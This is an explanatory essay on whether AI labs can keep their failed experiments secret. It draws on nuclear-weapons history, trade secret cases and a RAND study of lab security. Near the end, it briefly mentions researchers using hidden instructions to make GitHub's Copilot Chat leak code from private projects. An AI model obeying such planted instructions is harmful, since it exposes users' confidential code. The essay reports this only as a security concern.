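Some of the knowledge spread through people. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union as a prisoner after the Second World War. Between 1958 and 1960, he rebuilt a Soviet-style machine at the University of Virginia, largely from memory. His success showed engineers elsewhere that the design could work and gave them some of the details needed to build it, so some later teams did not have to start from nothing.

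### Can a country forget how to make a bomb?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took the opposite view in a 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*. The American weapons designers they interviewed said their work depended heavily on judgement. A newcomer needed years alongside experienced colleagues to learn which simplifications in a calculation were safe and which design changes were risky. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that much of this knowledge is tacit, and that a country could lose it if its designers retired without training successors. The two argued that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in this limited sense, since later designers would have to reinvent part of the skill.

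They also pointed out that countries that followed the United States usually took longer than the Manhattan Project's three years or so, even though they knew that a bomb could work. Britain needed nearly six years, from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because followers were slow for many reasons. The Soviets were short of uranium, and the French hydrogen bomb team was short of money. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (1986), Goldschmidt makes a similar point about the first French bomb. He calls a natural supply of uranium the "absolute condition", and France did not find one until the end of 1948.

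The same interview includes a case in which a follower developed the know-how alone. In the late 1950s the United States declined to share its submarine reactor technology with France and sold it only some enriched uranium. French engineers had to work out how to build the engine themselves, and had one by 1964. Goldschmidt thought the Americans had done France a great service by refusing, because what the engineers learned helped France build nuclear power stations later.

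Stronger evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument came after their article. In the 2000s the American government needed more of a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish an old warhead. The factory had closed, few records of the process survived, and nearly all the people who knew it had left. Re-establishing production caused a delay of about a year. Engineers first followed the old process closely but got a poor product. They then found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. This is what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge. Nobody had known at the time that the impurity mattered, so it was not in the records and the workers could not have passed it on.

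Both sides are partly right. A few capable people can get a basic version of a known technology working from public information and ordinary engineering skill, as the Livermore physicists did on paper and the centrifuge teams did with machines. MacKenzie and Spinardi have a stronger case on refined products, large-scale production and judging without a test whether a changed design will still work. Even then, recovering Fogbank took years rather than decades. The Americans knew that their predecessors had made it, so they kept looking until they found the problem.

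### What carries over to AI

| Case | What the follower knew | Time taken | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | That a bomb worked, which methods had succeeded, and much of the recipe from spies | 4 years from Stalin's order | About 1 to 3 years from spying; none available for Hiroshima or the Smyth Report |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1955 | Early American ideas, most of them wrong | Just over 6 years from the first atomic test | Little or none; part of the effort followed a dead end |
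| French hydrogen bomb, 1968 | That the weapon worked; from 1967, which of its own ideas was right | 8½ years from the first atomic test, 11 months from the hint | Probably months at most |
| Nth Country Experiment, 1964–67 | That a bomb worked, plus public science | 2½ years, for a design on paper | No estimate |
| Basic centrifuges in twenty countries | That a centrifuge worked, and in some cases published details | Often a few years | No estimate |

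The Soviet project grew several hundredfold after Hiroshima. A product launch is unlikely to have such an effect on a frontier lab, which is already spending billions on AI. But the lab still has to decide which methods to use its chips on, and proof that a method works can settle that, as o1 may have done for some of OpenAI's rivals.

Knowledge of failed approaches should in one respect be more useful in AI than it was in the nuclear race. A shortage of materials held back the Soviets, and knowing which designs the Americans had rejected did not give Kurchatov more uranium. AI labs are short of chips to run experiments, so skipping one that has already failed elsewhere frees chips for other work.

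Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb went out of date because he left in 1946 and the Americans did not find their mistake until 1950. A researcher who leaves an AI lab halfway through a project can mislead a new employer in the same way, by recommending an approach that the old lab is about to abandon.

The French case may be the closest to what ordinarily happens between AI labs. Carayol's colleagues had his paper for five months but took it seriously only after outside confirmation. Rival AI labs often have similar lists of ideas, so a casual remark about which one worked can be enough to show a lab which to pursue. The lab gains most from such a remark if someone on its own staff has already proposed the idea and been ignored.

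The nuclear cases are least like AI in how hard it is to carry out a recipe. The Soviets had to build reactors and factories before they could use what Fuchs had given them, while a lab with a rival's code needs no such construction. But a lab that hears only a description, and has to write its own code, is more like the Livermore physicists, except that it has no specialists to tell it how each experiment should turn out.

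## Does the law protect knowledge of what does not work?

The United States could hide the failure of its first hydrogen bomb design because revealing it was a crime. When an engineer leaves an AI lab for a rival, the lab has weaker legal protection, mainly the contracts she signed and trade secret law.

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a 1979 model law amended in 1985. In the text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the value may be "actual or potential". The information must also be hard for competitors to find by proper means, such as reading the literature or running their own tests. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 uses almost the same definition.

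Under the Uniform Act, knowledge of a failure can qualify as a trade secret. The official comment gives the example of long and expensive research "which proves that a certain process will not work", because a competitor could find the result very valuable. Under the older American standard, from 1939, a trade secret had to be in continuous use in its owner's business. That excluded most failed approaches, since a company doesn't use a method it has dropped. IPWatchdog (2017) notes that Thomas Edison, working under even older rules, could protect the records of his experiments only by keeping people out of his laboratory.

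Lawyers call secret knowledge of what does not work "negative know-how." Alder's finding that weekly blocks interfere with one another could be a trade secret if Alder guards it. But a lab that publishes a failure, as DeepSeek did with R1's rejected methods, gives up the secret. If Birch finds the same interference in its own tests, it can use the result freely.

### What the furnace case decided

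American lawyers often cite a 1986 appeal about furnaces. Metallurgical Industries, which recovered tungsten carbide from scrap, bought a furnace that didn't work well and made four changes to it, such as replacing one large crucible with several small ones. Irvin Bielefeldt, who represented the furnace's manufacturer, learned of the changes in confidence. After the manufacturer went bankrupt, he and three colleagues founded Fourtek and built a furnace with the same changes for another company, Smith International.

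The trial judge in *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek Inc* ended the case before the jury could decide it, partly because he thought the law didn't protect negative know-how. On appeal, Judge Thomas Gee (1986) disagreed and ordered a new trial of the claim against Bielefeldt. Gee reasoned that people reject alternatives whenever they choose anything, so choosing several small crucibles also means deciding against a single large one. He therefore found the distinction between positive and negative knowledge "unintelligible" in this case.

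The decision supports protecting knowledge of failed approaches less than it first appears to. Bielefeldt had allegedly taken a working design, so the case is mostly about knowledge of what works. Gee also declined to say that the distinction would never matter. A clearer test would be a case in which an engineer tells Birch only that the blocks failed and knows nothing about the mixture that worked.

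### Must the engineer repeat the mistake?

Suppose Alder's engineer joins Birch, and in her second week a colleague proposes weekly blocks. If she says "Alder tried that, and they interfere after a month", she probably reveals something Alder spent money to learn. If she stays silent, Birch may waste weeks of work and a lot of compute on a test whose result she already knows. She could also steer the group towards another idea without explaining why, but Alder could argue that she was using its secret.

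American law also lets employees keep the general knowledge, skill and experience they gain at work. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret*, California law generally protects negative know-how, but courts have trouble separating it from general skill. The engineer could safely mention that new learning can interfere with old in neural networks, because researchers have described this publicly since 1989. Alder's measurements of when its blocks fail are more likely to be trade secrets. Her feeling that "adding parts like this usually ends badly" is somewhere in between.

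The engineer would not necessarily be protected just because she remembered the result and copied no files. According to FindLaw, courts once refused to protect secrets that an employee remembered, but they no longer treat those secrets differently. *Can't Get It out of My Head* (Murphy, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of remembered information, including information that a person wrongly believes she thought of herself. Under the Uniform Act, someone who uses a secret is liable if she knew, or had reason to know, that she had learned it under a duty of confidence. An engineer who sincerely believes Alder's result was her own hunch may therefore still be at risk.

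Charles Tait Graves, an American trade secret lawyer, criticised this area of law in a 2007 article, *The Law of Negative Knowledge*. He argued that an employee who changes jobs can stop using a formula, but it is hard to see how she could stop using the knowledge that something fails, except by repeating the mistake. She could face a claim even if her new employer ended up with a completely different product, merely because she had developed it faster.

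In a 2014 article subtitled "Sisyphus' Entrepreneurship", the law professor Amir Khoury argued that the law should not protect negative trade secrets at all, because companies then waste effort repeating each other's failures. Ferzacca (2020), in *Transforming the Pile of Junk*, adds that such protection undercuts the rule that employees may keep their general skills.

The argument for legal protection is that failures cost money too. IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) responds to an Uber lawyer who had called it crazy to make employees feign amnesia and repeat old mistakes. It argues that a competitor that receives a list of failed experiments can catch up without the effort, investment and risk of the company that ran them. If rivals could always do this, companies might run fewer experiments.

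The strength of this argument depends on how much research the protection encourages. AI labs have greatly increased their spending on experiments while researchers moved freely between them, so leaks of failures have not obviously discouraged research. The labs might have spent even more without the leaks, but that lost research is harder to observe than the waste Khoury describes.

### Avoiding an experiment leaves no trace

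Even if Alder's failure is a trade secret, Alder must show that Birch acquired it improperly or used it. In most cases, a company looks for signs of its secret in the rival's product. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a lawsuit over design software in which the rival's program had the same odd bugs as the original. It also describes a lawsuit involving AllRide, a new self-driving car company that showed advanced abilities ten weeks after a former executive left WeRide, a competitor. An expert said AllRide could not have developed them so quickly by itself. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof, where WeRide's code required it.

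Tracing a stolen file into an AI model is harder, because even developers cannot fully explain how their models work. Tracing a failed approach is harder still, because Birch's model would contain no blocks whether or not Birch had heard about Alder's failure.

Birch's records might help. In the ten-route example, suppose both labs know that exactly one route works, and Alder has ruled out five. If Birch tested routes in random order, it would have a one-in-six chance of finding the right one before trying any of Alder's five dead ends. Avoiding all five would be suspicious, though Birch could reply that its engineers had read the literature or had good judgement. But Alder cannot see Birch's records before it sues. American plaintiffs usually get access only after a judge has decided that the complaint makes a plausible case, and such a complaint is hard to write without the records.

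Alder might lose even with the records, depending on how the court defines "use". In the 1981 case *Hurst v. Hughes Tool*, the same appeals court as in the furnace case found that a company had not really used information that told it only "what not to do". Gee explained that this ruling concerned use and did not decide whether such information could be a secret. The drafters of the Uniform Act cited a decision that points the other way, in which a company had to pay for the development costs it had saved on a product it never sold.

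*Waymo v. Uber* shows how difficult these cases are even when the evidence of copying is strong. Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that its former engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving to found a company that Uber then bought. Uber denied receiving any of the files. Waymo could show the downloads, but it also had to show that Uber's laser sensors depended on Waymo's secrets.

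In Waymo v. Uber, Judge William Alsup asked whether engineers were supposed to get a "frontal lobotomy" before their next job. The companies settled on the fifth day of the trial, in February 2018, before he had to answer. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer whose firm had defended Uber, concluded that it was still unclear whether negative know-how could be a trade secret under California and federal law.

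Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one file, a weekly report on the project's progress. It summarized 15 technical problems and included notes on earlier ones that the team had overcome. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that knowing about those problems had improved Uber's cars, since taking the document was enough.

### xAI v. OpenAI

The first major trade secret lawsuit between frontier labs failed because the judge saw too little evidence about the hiring company's own conduct. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued one of its own engineers, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking secrets about its model Grok to bring to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI separately on 24 September (Law360, *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*, 2025). Eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI within a short time, and xAI alleged that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had copied its source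 code. OpenAI called the suit groundless.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. She found that the complaint described what xAI's employees had done before they left, but no misconduct by OpenAI. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI had not alleged that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI.

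A court order that xAI won early on had made this harder. The order kept Li out of OpenAI until he had deleted xAI's material, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Since Li never started work there, xAI could not argue that he had used its secrets at OpenAI.

xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin refused in March, because xAI should have looked into the facts before it sued. xAI filed a new complaint that month. By then, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* (2026), its case had narrowed to a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he had revealed how it used reinforcement learning and other late-stage training for its model Grok 4, and that one slide bore the word "confidential".

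Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without leave to amend, for two main reasons. First, xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing secrets, since the word on the slide could have referred to the confidentiality of the recruitment. Second, even if Li had revealed secrets, OpenAI had at most received them passively, and acquiring a secret unlawfully requires active conduct.

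Lin also rejected the idea that asking a recruit to discuss past work amounts to encouraging theft. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she considered such questions a routine part of hiring. If they counted as encouraging theft, she wrote, employers could be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work".

The ruling matters for failed approaches because candidates naturally talk about them. An interviewer at Birch who asks "What was the hardest problem on your last project?" may well hear about the blocks. By Lin's reasoning, Birch would not be liable merely for listening, although Alder could still sue the candidate for disclosing the information.

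The law limits what an interviewer can ask for. In its lawsuit, filed on 10 July, Apple accuses OpenAI's hardware chief of telling candidates to bring prototypes and actual parts to "show and tell" sessions. It also says that a former Apple engineer downloaded Apple files while working for OpenAI. If Apple can prove this, OpenAI went far beyond listening to what candidates said. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

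On 13 July xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026) explains that OpenAI must show xAI sued in bad faith to get such an order, and that xAI's two losses are not enough. OpenAI argues that it wrote to xAI before the suit to ask for evidence and received none. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026), OpenAI also says the suit was meant to discourage staff from leaving.

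The size of the request may explain why few companies would sue over a dead end alone, especially since OpenAI left out part of its costs and the case never reached trial. In the ten-route example, with tests at $1 million each and a working product already on sale, knowing about five dead ends saves Birch $2.5 million on average. Alder could spend more than that trying to prove its case. A lawsuit may still deter other employees from talking, which could be worth more to Alder than winning.

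### Keeping the engineer away from the rival

Because use is so hard to prove, a company may prefer to stop its former employee from taking the new job at all. One way is the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which the Taiwanese court discussed when it barred Liang Mong-song from Samsung. The best-known American example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a senior PepsiCo manager who knew its plans for sports drinks and iced tea, accepted a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade. A federal appeals court compared PepsiCo to a team whose player had joined the opponents with the "playbook in hand". It agreed that Redmond could hardly make decisions at Quaker without relying on PepsiCo's plans, and kept him out of the job for about five months.

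Redmond could have helped Quaker just by knowing which of Quaker's plans PepsiCo was ready to counter, much as an engineer can help Birch just by knowing what fails. Courts elsewhere have accepted versions of the doctrine. Wiggin and Dana (2019) describe a 1999 decision in which the Arkansas Supreme Court gave it credence and upheld an order that barred former employees of a transport company from doing business with four of its customers for a year.

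California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their competitors are based, rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court reasoned that it would impose a non-compete agreement on an employee who had never signed one. The federal trade secrets act also restricts the doctrine. A court may set conditions on someone's new job only if there is evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what she knows.

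California also refuses to enforce ordinary non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Since January 2024, employees there have been able to sue over such agreements, even ones signed in another state. An engineer can therefore leave Alder on Friday and start at Birch on Monday, taking everything she remembers with her.

The rest of the United States came close to a similar rule in April 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission voted to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas struck the ban down that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The rules still differ from state to state, and enforceable non-competes make specialists less likely to change employers.

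In Britain, courts enforce non-competes if they are no wider than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some AI staff there from joining competitors for up to a year, while still paying them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, publicly urged staff not to sign such contracts and said people contacted him in despair every week.

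A lab that pays departing researchers to wait a year before joining a rival doesn't have to identify the failures it wants to protect or prove that anyone used them, as it would in a trade secret lawsuit. In AI, a year is long enough for many of those failures to stop mattering. But the lab has to pay for each researcher, and the wait also keeps rivals from using the general skill that trade secret law would let researchers take with them.

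### Europe and China

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, adopted in 2016, covers information that is secret, commercially valuable and reasonably protected, much like American law. It doesn't mention failed research, but under its preamble the commercial value can be potential, so a costly negative result could qualify. The directive also gives no ground for limiting employees' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment". Judges in the EU therefore have the same difficulty as judges in California in separating trade secrets from employees' own skills.

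Chinese rules may be more favourable to companies that want to protect knowledge of failed approaches. A 2020 interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court accepts that interim results can have commercial value. It also says that a company uses a secret when it adjusts or improves its business because of it, which could plausibly include cancelling an experiment. Once the owner has shown its protective measures and given reasonable signs of infringement, Chinese law can shift the burden of proof to the accused company. Chinese employers may also impose non-competes of up to two years on senior and technical staff, provided they pay monthly compensation.

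### Which failures can a court protect?

To win a trade secret case, a company has to say precisely what the secret was, and most dead ends are hard to describe after the fact. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) points out that companies document failures less well than successes, which makes the failures harder to protect. If nobody at Alder wrote down which block sizes the team tried, Alder would struggle to show what the engineer took with her.

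Alder has a much stronger case if the team kept a table of block sizes, settings and results, and the engineer copied it to a personal account in her last week. The table shows what the secret was, and Alder's computers recorded the download. As in Levandowski's criminal case, taking the file can be an offence even if nobody benefits. A court can order her to return the table and forbid Birch to use it, without working out why Birch skipped an experiment.

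The law can therefore protect documented failures that somebody copied, but it can do little about the remark that "they tried blocks and gave up". That remark is also more likely than the table to mislead a rival.

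## Can labs keep their failed experiments secret?

Once an engineer has told a rival that an approach failed, a court can seldom do much about it, so a lab that wants to keep its failed experiments secret has to prevent leaks. It could tell fewer people about each failure, restrict access to its experiment records, pay its staff to stay and protect its computers from intruders.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, is the most detailed study of these defences. It extends RAND's earlier work on protecting model weights (a model's parameters) to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Based on consultations with 20 experts, mostly in security, it describes five levels of protection. The first should stop an amateur with $1,000, and the fifth might stop a state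 that spends up to $1 billion on a single operation.

Their definition of an insight excludes failed experiments, since these improved nothing. But their guide for sorting the experts' comments includes "the importance of knowing what does not work".

Weights are easier to guard than know-how because they are a single large file that a lab can keep on a few servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, once said that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the weights file, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Some of the most important insights would fit into a phone call, and telling someone that weekly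 blocks don't work would take even less time.

### Splitting the staff into compartments

A lab can divide its staff into groups that see only what their own work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how that data affects another team's secret training recipe. At the first level, which has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second, the other team's leader sends her only a summary. At the third, each compartment has a codeword, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert. At the fourth, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment, and a security officer checks the summary before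 it reaches her on a physical storage device. Staff at this level cannot work remotely and may have to live on site.

A summary of this kind is likely to leave out failures, because the person writing it knows what Dr Chen asked but not which bad idea she is about to try.

In the ten-route example, suppose Alder knows that exactly one route works and assigns two teams to find it. If the teams share their results, they never repeat a test and need an average of three rounds, with two tests per round. If each team tests the routes in its own random order and hears only of the other's success, they need an average of 3.85 rounds, which is 28% more time and compute. But an engineer who then leaves for Birch knows about 3.3 dead ends on average instead of five. A manager who saw both teams' results could prevent repeated tests, but Birch could then hire the manager.

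Since at least 2024, OpenAI has limited which employees can share information about certain projects, a practice known as "information tenting". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that people working on o1, then code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the system as restricting the flow of code, data and conversations between teams. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* notes that fewer people can improve a model when a company restricts access to it. OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach.

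The secrecy around o1 only partly worked. Reuters reported the project and its code name in July 2024, two months before the launch, though its source said the method was a tightly kept secret even inside OpenAI. Rivals had their own reasoning models soon after the launch.

### What compartments cost the Manhattan Project

General Groves wrote in his memoir that compartmentalizing knowledge was "the very heart of security". His rule was that each person should know everything he needed for his job and nothing else.

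Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, later described how this rule endangered Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee that enriched uranium. A visiting colleague, Emilio Segrè, saw workers handling large tanks of uranium solution. They had been careful with dry uranium, but nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, so much less uranium is needed to start a chain reaction in solution. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain, but Feynman first had to tell the officers in charge that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could speak freely.

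Feynman also supervised a group of soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing the purpose of the calculations. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them the purpose, they solved nine in three months. Feynman credited their new enthusiasm for the speedup, but the group had also found better ways to organise the work.

Separation also helped keep a rejected method out of use. The project's reviewers had passed over thermal diffusion, a way of enriching uranium that the Navy was developing, because making bomb material with it alone would have taken far too much steam. The Army's project then had little contact with the Navy's. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer learned of the Navy's progress and realised that the method could do the first part of the enrichment and supply the project's other plants with partly enriched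 uranium. Groves approved a plant that June, and it was running by the autumn. Closer contact might have led the project to use the method sooner, though the reviewers' own judgement had also delayed it.

Los Alamos was the exception to Groves's rule. Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists had to talk to one another to design a bomb, and he held a weekly colloquium where staff scientists could hear about problems outside their own work. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it, though he continued to restrict contact with other sites. Edward Condon, the associate director, still found the security policy too strict and resigned in 1943 after about six weeks. He told Oppenheimer that it meant working "with three hands tied behind your back".

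The open discussion that helped the bomb's designers also helped Klaus Fuchs. As one of the laboratory's theorists, he could learn far more than his job required and pass it to the Soviets.

### Locking up the records and paying people to stay

Alder could let its teams talk freely and restrict access only to the database of experiment results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' second security level includes basic limits on who can read sensitive files, and they think most labs could reach it at little cost. The third level adds software that monitors for unusual behaviour, such as an employee suddenly opening hundreds of files from other teams.

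Labs can lock their records of failed experiments, but results rarely stay in one database. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list researchers' own notebooks, chat logs, drafts of talks and abandoned code among the places where copies survive. Abandoned code is an especially good source of information about failed approaches, and it may have no one looking after it. Locking the records also hurts the lab, because people who can't see earlier failures may repeat them. The AI agents that Liu and colleagues tested were slower to make useful progress without such records.

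Pay can discourage people who know about failed experiments from leaving. AI companies give much of it in shares that vest gradually, so employees who quit lose the shares they have not yet earned. In August 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving some researchers and engineers special bonuses, in some cases worth millions of dollars, spread over two years.

A rival can get around this by compensating recruits for whatever they give up. Suppose Alder's engineer would lose $3 million in shares. If tests cost $1 million each and the product is already on sale, her knowledge of five dead ends saves Birch $2.5 million, so Birch would not pay $3 million for that knowledge alone. If each test costs $10 million, the same knowledge saves $25 million, and replacing her shares is worthwhile even before Birch counts her skill.

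Competition for staff also pushes companies to make these terms more generous. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new employees must stay six months before any shares vest. In May 2024 Vox had revealed that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

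Vesting delays leaks by giving engineers a reason to stay, but they keep learning about new failures in the meantime, so their knowledge is still current when they leave. A paid non-compete keeps an engineer away from the lab for months while her knowledge goes out of date.

### Keeping thieves out

Some defences work because model weights are large. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Copying hundreds of gigabytes would then take a thief a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice. This does little to protect a table of failed block sizes, because the table is small enough to email.

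A patient insider can avoid detection, as the case of Google engineer Linwei Ding shows. According to American prosecutors, he copied material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argues that such prosecutions come too late because they catch spies already inside, and that the aim should be to prevent the theft.

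Labs can also leak secrets by accident. In March 2026, a badly configured content management system at Anthropic exposed internal documents about the then-unreleased Claude Mythos, according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*. RAND's experts judged that even the least capable attackers could exploit mistakes like this, as well as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

Better defences would not necessarily keep China from catching up. Helen Toner (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the US Senate that intruders and insiders could take algorithmic secrets from American companies. But she said that Chinese AI scientists are innovative, and that a policy assuming their progress comes only from theft would be mistaken.

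### When AI agents write down the failures

People often don't record why an idea failed. An AI agent that runs experiments leaves a log of its plans, code and results, which the lab needs to check the agent's work. Failures that would once have stayed in an engineer's head become text that the lab can search and keep, but someone else can also copy it.

*The Life of a Negative Result* describes what such logs contain. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI models, had 18 models try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a model. It published the records of 153 runs, the longest of which lasted 8.7 days. The logs show that Grok 4.5 twice rejected a promising change because of a bug it had introduced. Claude Opus 5 retested a setting it had judged useless after the rest of the recipe had changed, and got its best result so far.

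Some agents also deliberately record their failures. In a project on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, all 650 conjectures from the first round failed. The system then listed 106 candidates, noting the conditions under which each had failed and what would justify trying it again. It read this list at the start of the next round.

A log like this is worth more to Birch than gossip, because Birch could read the code and see whether a bug caused the failure. Birch could also give the whole log to its own agents, which would probably find much of it relevant, because the models in Prime Intellect's test proposed largely the same ideas as one another and none found a fundamentally new method. For the same reason, Birch's agents might rediscover many of the failures that take less compute to find without help.

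If agents run most of the experiments, an engineer who changes labs may know a smaller share of what failed, but a thief who reaches the logs gets nearly all of it. Although Alder can guard its logs more easily than its engineers' memories because the logs are on its servers, a breach would do more damage than an engineer leaving.

Alder may also want to train its own models on the logs, as Anthropic could with the records of its researchers' detours. Such a model might steer its users away from approaches that failed at Alder. If Alder sold access to the model, a Birch engineer could ask it whether weekly blocks were worth trying and be told no, based on Alder's failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that labs don't train models on highly sensitive insights if outsiders will see the models' answers, unless a review finds that little could leak.

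An internal assistant that can read every team's files can cause the same problem between compartments, because it may tell Dr Chen what her colleagues are not allowed to tell her. In 2025 security researchers showed that outsiders could also use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, leak code from private projects. At RAND's fourth level, labs would ban coding assistants that run on outside computers. Labs could restrict each agent to one compartment's records, but the agents would then repeat failures recorded in other compartments.

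### Could the state classify failures?

The American government has so far mostly offered advice on protecting AI secrets. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the annual defence law, requires the National Security Agency to write guidance against theft by hostile states. The agency must identify which parts of AI development would help those states progress if they gained access to them. Records of failed experiments could qualify, though the law doesn't mention them. The section doesn't require companies to follow the guidance. A House bill, *H.R. 3919*, would have the agency write an "AI Security Playbook". A Senate bill on companies that supply frontier models to the military, S. 4656, lists the theft of model weights first among the incidents it covers.

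Nuclear secrecy goes much further. The Atomic Energy Act covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, unless the government has declassified it, so failed designs are as secret as successful ones. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that this information is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as someone creates it, even in a private laboratory.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether the government could classify AI research in this way, without specifically endorsing the idea. As an example of successful secrecy, they cite American physicists' wartime decision to withhold their finding that carbon absorbs few neutrons. German physicists had wrongly ruled out using carbon in reactors, and the secrecy kept them from learning of their mistake. Keeping a successful result secret can therefore leave a rival believing that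 a workable approach fails, though Park and colleagues doubt that the error mattered much in this case.

Nobody seems to have proposed classifying failed AI experiments, and the legal case for doing so would be weak. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be hard to show even for a dangerous method, and a training method that gave no gain would hardly ever qualify. They also think the constitutional right to free speech probably protects algorithms but not model weights, so the government would have the least power over algorithms, the secrets that labs find hardest to guard.

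Government attempts to block publication have a poor record, even on nuclear weapons. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere.

Classification would also limit what American labs could tell one another, so they would repeat one another's failures. A lab might not hear that a training method had made another lab's model dangerous, much as workers at Oak Ridge didn't know that water makes a chain reaction in enriched uranium more likely.

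The government can also ask for secrecy informally. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it, but it is unclear whether all of them paused. The matter stayed private from the summer until December. But OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in some encryption independently, and another lab could presumably do the same.

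### How long does the secret last?

Nobody has measured how long AI labs keep their failures secret, but a few cases give a rough idea.

| What was secret | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Disappointing first results from OpenAI's Orion model, 2024 | About 2 months, until the press reported them |
| What a lab's employees know beyond well-connected outsiders | About 2.5 months, by Shlegeris's guess |
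| American companies' development decisions, 1985 | 12 to 18 months |
| The failure of the Super, the first American design for a hydrogen bomb | About 4 years |

The Super's failure was a state secret, but the US government revealed part of it in June 1954, when it published the transcript of Oppenheimer's security clearance hearing. In the hearing, he had called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing". By then Soviet scientists had given up their own version. The technical details stayed secret for decades.

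Rival labs probably hear within two months to a year that a frontier lab has dropped an important approach. The details they would need to judge the failure, such as the sizes and settings of the experiments, may stay secret for longer, unless someone takes the records or hires the engineer who ran them.

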